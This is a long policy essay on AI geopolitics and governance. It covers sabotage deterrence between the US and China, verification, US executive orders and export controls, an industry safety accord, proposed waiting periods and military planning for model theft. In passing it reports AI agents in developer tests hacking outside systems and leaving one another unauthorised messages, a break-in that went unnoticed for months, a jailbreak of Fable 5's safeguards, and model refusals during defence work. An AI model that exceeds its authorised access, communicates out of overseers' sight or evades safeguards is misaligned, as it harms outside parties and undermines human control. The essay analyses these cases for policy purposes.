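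Developers can often recover from sabotage because, as Abecassis points out, they measure a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the trouble began. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a data centre, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' projects but did not stop either one.

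A delay might be enough for a state that wants only to keep up, since a six-month delay would erase nearly all of American developers' current lead. But China would have to keep up the sabotage, and the United States would presumably do the same to China. Sabotage could also backfire, because someone who secretly tampers with a model's training data cannot be sure how the finished model will behave. An attack meant to prevent a loss of control might help cause one.

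It is also unclear whether the prospect of delay would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja) argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state and that a sabotaged project costs it 10 in wasted money. The state should go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. If no money would be wasted, the state would be deterred only if sabotage were certain to succeed. A rival could strengthen the deterrent by threatening other things the state values, but Abecassis warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

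Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest proposal. The original paper argued that states seeking an AI monopoly should expect rivals to disable their projects, and discouraging recklessness would achieve much less than that.

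### Would anyone believe the threat, or go to war over it?

An attack on a power station that supplies an American data centre is an attack on American infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind to show that vague threats can work. But the threat of a nuclear response would discourage China from carrying out the third step on MAIM's list.

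Covert sabotage is safer for the attacker, but it makes a poor warning. If the developer blames a failed training run on bad luck, its government learns nothing about what China will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent regardless of who carries it out. That risk may be enough to discourage investment, but escalating warnings require the target to know who is sending them, and a runaway model could also cause a strange failure.

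Current norms also make the threat less credible. Training an AI model is a normal business activity, while firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear power's territory is close to unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion could change, but the threat would be weakest before it did.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China will use sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as proposed. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States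 does not back down. That might not lead to war, because American developers could just move their work somewhere safer, but it is still a large risk to take for a 25% chance of success. The percentages are one researcher's judgement. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, as Fearon thinks, the 70% estimate should be lower, and so should both results.

The MAIM proposal is mostly about a country that is behind attacking the one in front. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, considers three scenarios in which a state uses force to stop the balance of power from shifting against it. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If they are right, China might have to worry about American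 strikes on its data centres even after the United States had reached AGI first.

Burdette and Demelash look at how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker could lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. According to Import AI, a newsletter that quotes their paper, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is a problem for MAIM, which works only if governments take superintelligence seriously. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of a race, but the same warnings could persuade a leader that a preventive attack was worth the risk.

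China may not want to attack American AI projects. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it might be content to let the Americans go first and then follow quickly. That strategy looks sensible because AI has so far advanced in many small steps.

### Does better security make an attack more likely?

Securing a network against spies who want to copy a model's weights also keeps out hackers who want to corrupt them and hides the project's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against trying to keep out the most capable states. They would protect weights only from terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. They say stronger measures would take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. Their list of covert sabotage also includes stealing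 weights, which narrows the gap between rivals without damaging anything.

Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should not aim for RAND's fifth security level, because China has less need to bomb an American project if it can hack it.

This is uncomfortable to recommend, because a thief may handle a dangerous model carelessly. Anthropic is also doing the opposite by delaying its next model. If other companies do the same, the easy, quiet forms of sabotage will gradually disappear, leaving the violent ones.

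Mazarr thinks that would be no great loss. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own so that it does not have to rely on the promise. In his view, MAD kept the peace because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the policy. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that there would be no single moment when an attack made sense. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States would add a threat of massive retaliation and deliberately keep China uncertain about its progress.

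Whether a well-protected project calms a rival depends on how the rival thinks the project is progressing. If China thinks that American AI is advancing gradually, strong defences remove the temptation to interfere. But China might attack before the defences are finished if it thinks that the Americans are about to achieve dominance and that it will soon lose its chance to stop them. Mazarr's advice to hide facilities seems riskier than his advice to harden them, because a government that cannot see a project will probably assume the worst.

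Governments could guard model weights closely without hiding the project. A developer might secure its model while its government declared the data centres' locations, number of chips and general purpose. A rival could then monitor the project without being able to steal from it. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the two countries may even want each other's models to be secure, just as each generally prefers the other to guard its nuclear weapons well. He suspects that good AI security is so hard that they may have to develop it together and publish the designs for others to test. In that case, neither side's security improvements would surprise the other.

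### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far preferred talks to open threats. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and officials have described the result differently. Trump said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China's account said that they should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent was the most specific, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree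 on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that people rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. It would also be much harder to check, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it.

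As reported, none of this limits how capable a model either country may build or defines what kind of project the other would refuse to tolerate. The incident channel could still prevent a mistake. If a Chinese data centre lost power during a crisis, American officials could quickly deny responsibility and offer help. A guilty government would also deny responsibility, however, so China would need some way to check the denial. Brundage recalls that the superpowers set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, so it is encouraging that this channel exists before a comparable scare over AI.

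Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium for a similar reason. Armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to build the means of verification. Accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment might also encourage cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation could emerge once a model of the race includes these risks.

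Brundage would reserve force for extreme cases, in which a state had broken a clear safety standard and a coalition was ready to act. Before using force, the coalition could withhold new chips, impose tariffs or switch off chips remotely. Limiting the threat of sabotage to these cases would avoid two of MAIM's worst problems, because the agreement would define what was prohibited and inspectors would supply evidence of violations. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

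### What verification would require

Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. That is feasible while so few companies make them, though it will be harder if China builds a separate supply chain. Inspectors would also need to know who is using the chips, since a company can rent a data centre in another country. Brundage cites a report of Chinese engineers carrying suitcases of hard drives abroad to use rented data centres.

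The hardest task is finding out what the chips are doing, which outside observation alone is unlikely to show. Brundage suggests accounting for as much computing power as possible, so that little is left for secret projects. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can explain how it uses 95% of them. The other 50,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model, if that takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. To leave fewer than 10,000, inspectors would have to account for more than 99%.

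Inspectors would have to check compliance without learning the developer's secrets, or no company would let them in. Special hardware could confirm that a model had not changed in forbidden ways. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would read a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that such AI inspectors do not yet exist and might arrive too late, and each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

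Even if all of this worked, any limit on computing power would need regular tightening as training methods improved. Brundage suggests that in the meantime the two countries could warn each other before releasing major models and let researchers visit each other's laboratories. Past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so he wants the technical work to begin well before there is a treaty to enforce.

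## Do current government policies put control or speed first?

Without a treaty, each government decides what its developers must do about theft and loss of control. The American government mostly relies on recommendations and voluntary cooperation. It has forced a developer to withdraw its newest models only once, in June 2026, and it lifted the order after 18 days. The European Union and California have binding rules, but it is doubtful how well they cover failures like those of 2026.

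### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explicitly puts speed first. It opens by recommending that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and consider withholding AI funding from states that regulate it heavily.

On theft, the plan recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials help leading developers protect themselves from hackers and insiders. It also calls for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but only for military and intelligence use. On loss of control, it recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and tests of frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The stated reason for the research is that unpredictable models are hard for armed forces to rely on. This is a good reason to fund research on control,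 but not to hold back a useful model that is poorly understood.

These are recommendations to federal agencies, mostly without deadlines. A developer could ignore all of them without breaking a rule.

### The June executive order

The executive order of June 2026 followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, reportedly called the president to warn that the measure would hurt the country in its race with China. Trump then cancelled the signing. He said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive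 order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The final version allows 30 days. Sacks approved of the change and said it let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The order places nearly all of its duties on federal agencies. They had 60 days to develop the NSA's secret test, which decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it first. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing and sets no penalty for not taking part. They add that companies that decline may find it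 harder to win government contracts. However, developers cannot decline the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result.

According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House met its 1 August deadline for the testing framework but did not disclose what was in it or when companies would start using it. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the test is.

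Even a demanding test would miss much of the problem, because it measures how well a model can hack, not whether the model obeys its developer or whether the developer can protect the weights. The review also happens just before release, but the attack on Hugging Face came out of an in-house test, mostly of an unreleased model. OpenAI could therefore have followed the order perfectly and still had the same accident. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly argues that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and neglect how people run and contain it.

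Sacks's argument about China is also weaker than it looks. A longer review before release would cost a company sales, but the company could still use the model in-house to build the next one. A later release would also give Chinese developers less to copy. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably mattered more to the companies' revenue than to the American lead.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took a much less voluntary step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.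 Breaking export law can bring large fines and prison. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a set of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, said Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report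 malicious activity.

Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry complaints and to fear that foreign rivals would gain ground. No official has confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The episode shows that the government will stop a leading company when a specific danger alarms it, in this case misuse of the model by foreigners. A licence requirement does little to prevent loss of control or theft. The legal basis was untested. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The administration restricted remote use of the model in June, yet it has a policy of not enforcing a January 2025 rule that put model weights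 themselves under export control.

The letter made the June order less voluntary in practice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He also said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure, according to S&P Global (2026). When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, OpenAI complied but objected to the process. An unpredictable threat may get companies to cooperate more than the law requires, but they cannot plan around it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

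### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
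2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more of the companies' work than the June order because it includes training. If it had existed in July, it would have applied to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But none of the four layers mentions protecting a model's weights from theft.

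The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no deadline or penalty and leaves each company to find its own auditor and testing method. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

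OpenAI already had something like the first two layers before the July attack, but staff kept testing after the June alert. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor and a board committee could be harder to ignore, but the accord offers no remedy if a board does nothing.

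The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks took it to mean that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A few days earlier, Trump had said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work. A task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but to impose new duties on companies, the government would still need an act of Congress or an agency with the power to issue binding rules.

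### What Europe, California and China require

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

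The law addresses both theft and loss of control, but "adequately secure" could mean secure against criminals or against a foreign intelligence service. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over break-ins that began in tests of their agents. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as the American order.

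California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific but carries much smaller fines. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how they secure unreleased weights and handle the risks of using models in-house. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model.

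SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its fine. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they kill or injure someone, though the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, probably nobody would be injured, so the developer might not have to report the kind of theft the state most needs to know about. A company can also satisfy the law with paperwork. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another that it treats as the real one.

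China requires companies to pass a security assessment before launching many public chatbots, but those rules deal largely with content and do not cover models that a company uses only in-house. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are more relevant to theft. They cover 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne, and exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk. The draft exempts technology that is already public. It also exempts access through websites and apps, which Washington had treated as an export in June. Since most leading Chinese models are free to download, the controls would mainly keep unpublished methods and private models in the country, and would not require developers to show that they can control what they build.

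### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to replace voluntary promises with law. His November proposals would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what each of the five would involve:

1. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it or use it in-house, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
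2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
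5. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei suggests no figures for the thresholds.

The first two would fill the largest gap in the American measures, because they begin before a model is released. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. thezvi agrees with him on these points but doubts that audits would have consequences. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

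Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. To see why, suppose the next generation of a model takes 180 days of research with the old model's help, and the new model speeds up research by a factor *s*. If the developer has to wait *w* days before using the new model, the next generation takes *w* + (180 − *w*)/*s* days.

| Waiting period | If the new model doubles the pace | If it raises the pace tenfold |
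|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The rule slows development relatively little while AI is only a moderate help, and most when an intelligence explosion threatens. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four model generations a year, however fast its models worked. Anthropic's 14-day wait would in theory allow 26.

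A developer could get around the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable", or by describing ordinary research as safety work. The extra time would also help only if people used it well. Ninety days would not have been enough to catch Anthropic's January break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Capture and the fear of China

According to Axios, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes the same charge in Freedom Bunker, arguing that rules made for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. OpenAI had faced a similar suspicion in June, when it asked for compulsory testing before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants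 AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed the request to genuine safety concerns but also to business interests, since such tests would favour large companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

Legal bills are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so they are unlikely to keep start-ups from competing at the frontier, and Amodei would exempt smaller companies anyway. A speed limit might still help whoever is ahead when it takes effect, because rivals could not use a sudden burst of automated research to overtake them.

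Le Pogam is more persuasive about the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. After Lutnick's letter, that is a practical worry. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If every country adopted a ban, it would address loss of control more directly than a waiting period, but an American ban alone would leave China to develop the technology without American competition.

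Amodei's wait would have the same problem to a lesser degree. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would join a slowdown and expects it to support safeguards mainly to reduce the American lead. If Chinese developers started six and a half months behind, sped up just as the Americans did and never waited, a 90-day American wait would let them catch up in about 19 months if new models doubled the pace of research, and in about eight months if new models raised it tenfold. The objection is therefore strongest when models greatly speed up research, which is the situation Amodei designed the rule for. However, the calculation assumes that China has enough chips to automate research at the American pace, which it currently lacks. Amodei would pair his rules with chip export controls and limits on Chinese companies' remote use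 of foreign data centres. Without those measures, the waiting period would be much harder to defend.

### Too much power in too few hands?

Restricting who can use a powerful model also gives power to whoever sets the restrictions. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could "weaponize" the NSA's discretion under the June order against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

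Companies can abuse such power too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it quietly sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model. Researchers objected, and the company apologised and began telling users, according to *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The center argues that such restrictions would gain less than a year because open models follow so closely behind, and it would rather put the effort into repairing software. The administration has instead proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027.

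Other countries have even less say. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some may now prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep.

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects control to pass gradually to intelligence agencies without anyone planning it. Once the NSA sees every important model a month before release, officials can delay a model by taking longer to test it, and few developers will risk releasing it without their approval. Because the tests are secret, the agencies can then argue that only they are qualified to run them. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and that governments will act on them. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent evaluators to become so good at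 testing that the NSA has no reason to take over.

This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. When officials decide who may use a model, they gain power over every customer. They gain much less power by requiring a developer to limit how much data can leave its servers, or to stop a test when its AI agents take over a machine. Security rules would still have to guarantee access for outside evaluators. But a government worried about theft and loss of control could start with the developers' own security and testing, which Washington has so far left to voluntary commitments.

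## What do these risks mean for defence planning?

Armed forces already use frontier models in war, so defence planners have to prepare for model theft and loss of control before lawmakers decide what developers must do about them, and while experts still disagree about how likely they are.

### Planning without agreeing on the odds

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued that the consequences of AGI would be serious enough to justify preparing now, without trying to guess whether it would arrive in a few years, in a few decades or never. That is a reasonable starting point, but serious consequences could justify almost any expense, so planners also need a way to choose between measures.

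Defence planners can look for measures that would help in several emergencies. Suppose a headquarters relies on one model. Keeping a second one ready costs $10 million a year, and losing the first with no replacement would do $200 million of damage. The backup is worth buying if the chance of losing the first model is above 5% a year. One official thinks there is a 10% chance each year that misalignment will force the model's withdrawal, and another puts it at 0.1%. If both accept a 6% chance each year of losing the model for an ordinary reason, such as a cyberattack or a contract dispute, both should buy the backup. They would still disagree about measures that help only against a runaway AI.

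The 6% figure is invented, but ordinary losses of access do happen. Twice in the first half of 2026, government orders cut off access to Anthropic's models for people who relied on them.

Stronger measures can wait for a warning sign only if they are quick. An officer can disconnect a network within minutes of an alarm. But if changing suppliers takes six months and the warning comes one month ahead, the headquarters should have started five months before the warning. Planners should pay for slow measures in advance and tie quick ones to signs that a duty officer can recognise. For example, if agents start leaving one another unauthorised messages, the officer stops the run. OpenAI's staff saw such a sign on 27 June and decided to let their test continue. A written rule would have made it harder to continue, though staff will soon stop respecting a rule that halts work every week without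 good reason.

Rehearsals reveal gaps in written plans. In RAND's exercise about an attack on Los Angeles by AI agents, the players found that two of the responses they wanted were incompatible. A headquarters could learn a lot from a much cheaper test, such as switching off its AI model for a day without notice and seeing which jobs the staff can still do.

### A theft in the middle of a crisis

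Suppose Chinese ships are gathering around Taiwan, and an American headquarters is using a commercial frontier model to sort intelligence, compare plans and schedule supplies. The model's developer then calls to say that somebody copied the weights about ten days ago. The developer suspects China but cannot be sure.

The headquarters' own copy works as it did before the theft. The stolen weights do not contain the headquarters' plans unless the developer trained the model on classified material, in which case an adversary may be able to extract some of it. The plans and the officers' questions are in the system's logs, which an intruder who reached the weights may also have reached. Until investigators rule that out, the staff should assume that China has read the logs.

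Even without the logs, China can now experiment on the model in private. If one disguise in 200 would fool the model into overlooking a missile launcher, someone who tries 1,000 disguises on a stolen copy has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. The danger varies with what the headquarters uses the model for:

| Use of the model | What an adversary could do with a copy | First step |
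|---|---|---|
| Agents that can change military networks | Find inputs that make them misbehave | Suspend at once |
| Sorting images and intercepted messages | Practise hiding things from it | Suspend for urgent threats, and have people recheck recent results |
| Comparing plans | Describe the situation to it and see which plan it prefers | Continue, but have officers draw up options without it |
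| Scheduling supplies | Learn little without the supply data | Continue with spot checks |

The report of a theft could be false, so switching everything off, though simpler, could deprive the headquarters of a useful tool for no reason. China might even spread a false report to cause this. Suppose suspending image sorting would do 20 units of harm and continuing after a real theft would do 100. The headquarters should then suspend it if the theft is more than 20% likely. For supply schedules, suspension might do 40 units of harm and continued use after a real theft only 10, so the headquarters should keep using the tool even if it is certain of the theft.

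These steps are for cases where the thief only copied the model. An intruder might also have altered it, so technicians should check the headquarters' copy against a digital fingerprint stored elsewhere. Until they finish, nobody should take irreversible action on the model's advice.

After a suspected theft, the developer knows most about the intrusion, the intelligence agencies know most about the likely thief, and the commander knows how losing the model would affect operations. If nobody has settled in advance who decides whether to keep using it, they may spend hours arguing. A workable rule would let the commander suspend any use immediately but require a named senior official to approve its return, after hearing from the people investigating the theft. The contract should require the developer to report a suspected theft within hours.

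The best replacement is another developer's model that is already approved for classified networks and that staff have tried on the same tasks. The next best options are an older model kept offline and officers who still know how to do the work. All of these take time to arrange. When the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in March 2026, it allowed up to 180 days for an orderly withdrawal. An emergency switch would be faster, but probably still too slow for a crisis that lasts a week.

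### Depending on a supplier

The Pentagon issued that order after a dispute with Anthropic over who decides how the armed forces may use a commercial model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

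The war with Iran had begun on 28 February, and the Pentagon was fighting it with the help of Claude, which it was about to ban. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American forces used to choose targets. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

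The Pentagon argues that it needs reliable models, because people could die if one refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system on which a mission depends.

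Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for its opinions, and that the company had been open about its restrictions from the start. Two courts have ruled differently under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of the company and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

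On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that this law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work, although other federal agencies may still buy it.

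On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

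The Pentagon is right to worry about a supplier that can restrict or change a model its forces depend on. But the majority's reasoning would apply to any frontier model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but no developer can fully explain its own model. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. An "any lawful use" clause binds the company but cannot guarantee that the model will answer. A contract would be more useful if it required notice before any change and gave the armed forces the right to keep a tested version for a fixed period. Staff would also need to try the model on realistic missions to find its refusals before an operation starts.

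Banning a supplier also leaves fewer alternatives. If each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1% with three suppliers and 1% with two. But developers share cloud companies, chips and training techniques, so a common fault could disable every model at once. If the chance of such a fault is 2%, it adds more risk than losing the third supplier does.

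Tyler Saltsman, who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner, proposes smaller models that the armed forces would run themselves without an internet connection. No supplier could withdraw such a model during an operation. However, Saltsman sells these models. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, he complains that larger models rely on old data and blames this for the bombing of a school in Iran. But an offline model would go out of date even faster unless somebody kept updating it by hand.

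### When the model itself is the problem

If an intruder tampers with a model, technicians can restore a copy from before the attack. Spare copies do not help if the model is misaligned, because they all have the same fault. Headquarters therefore need at least one alternative model from a different developer, even if it performs slightly worse.

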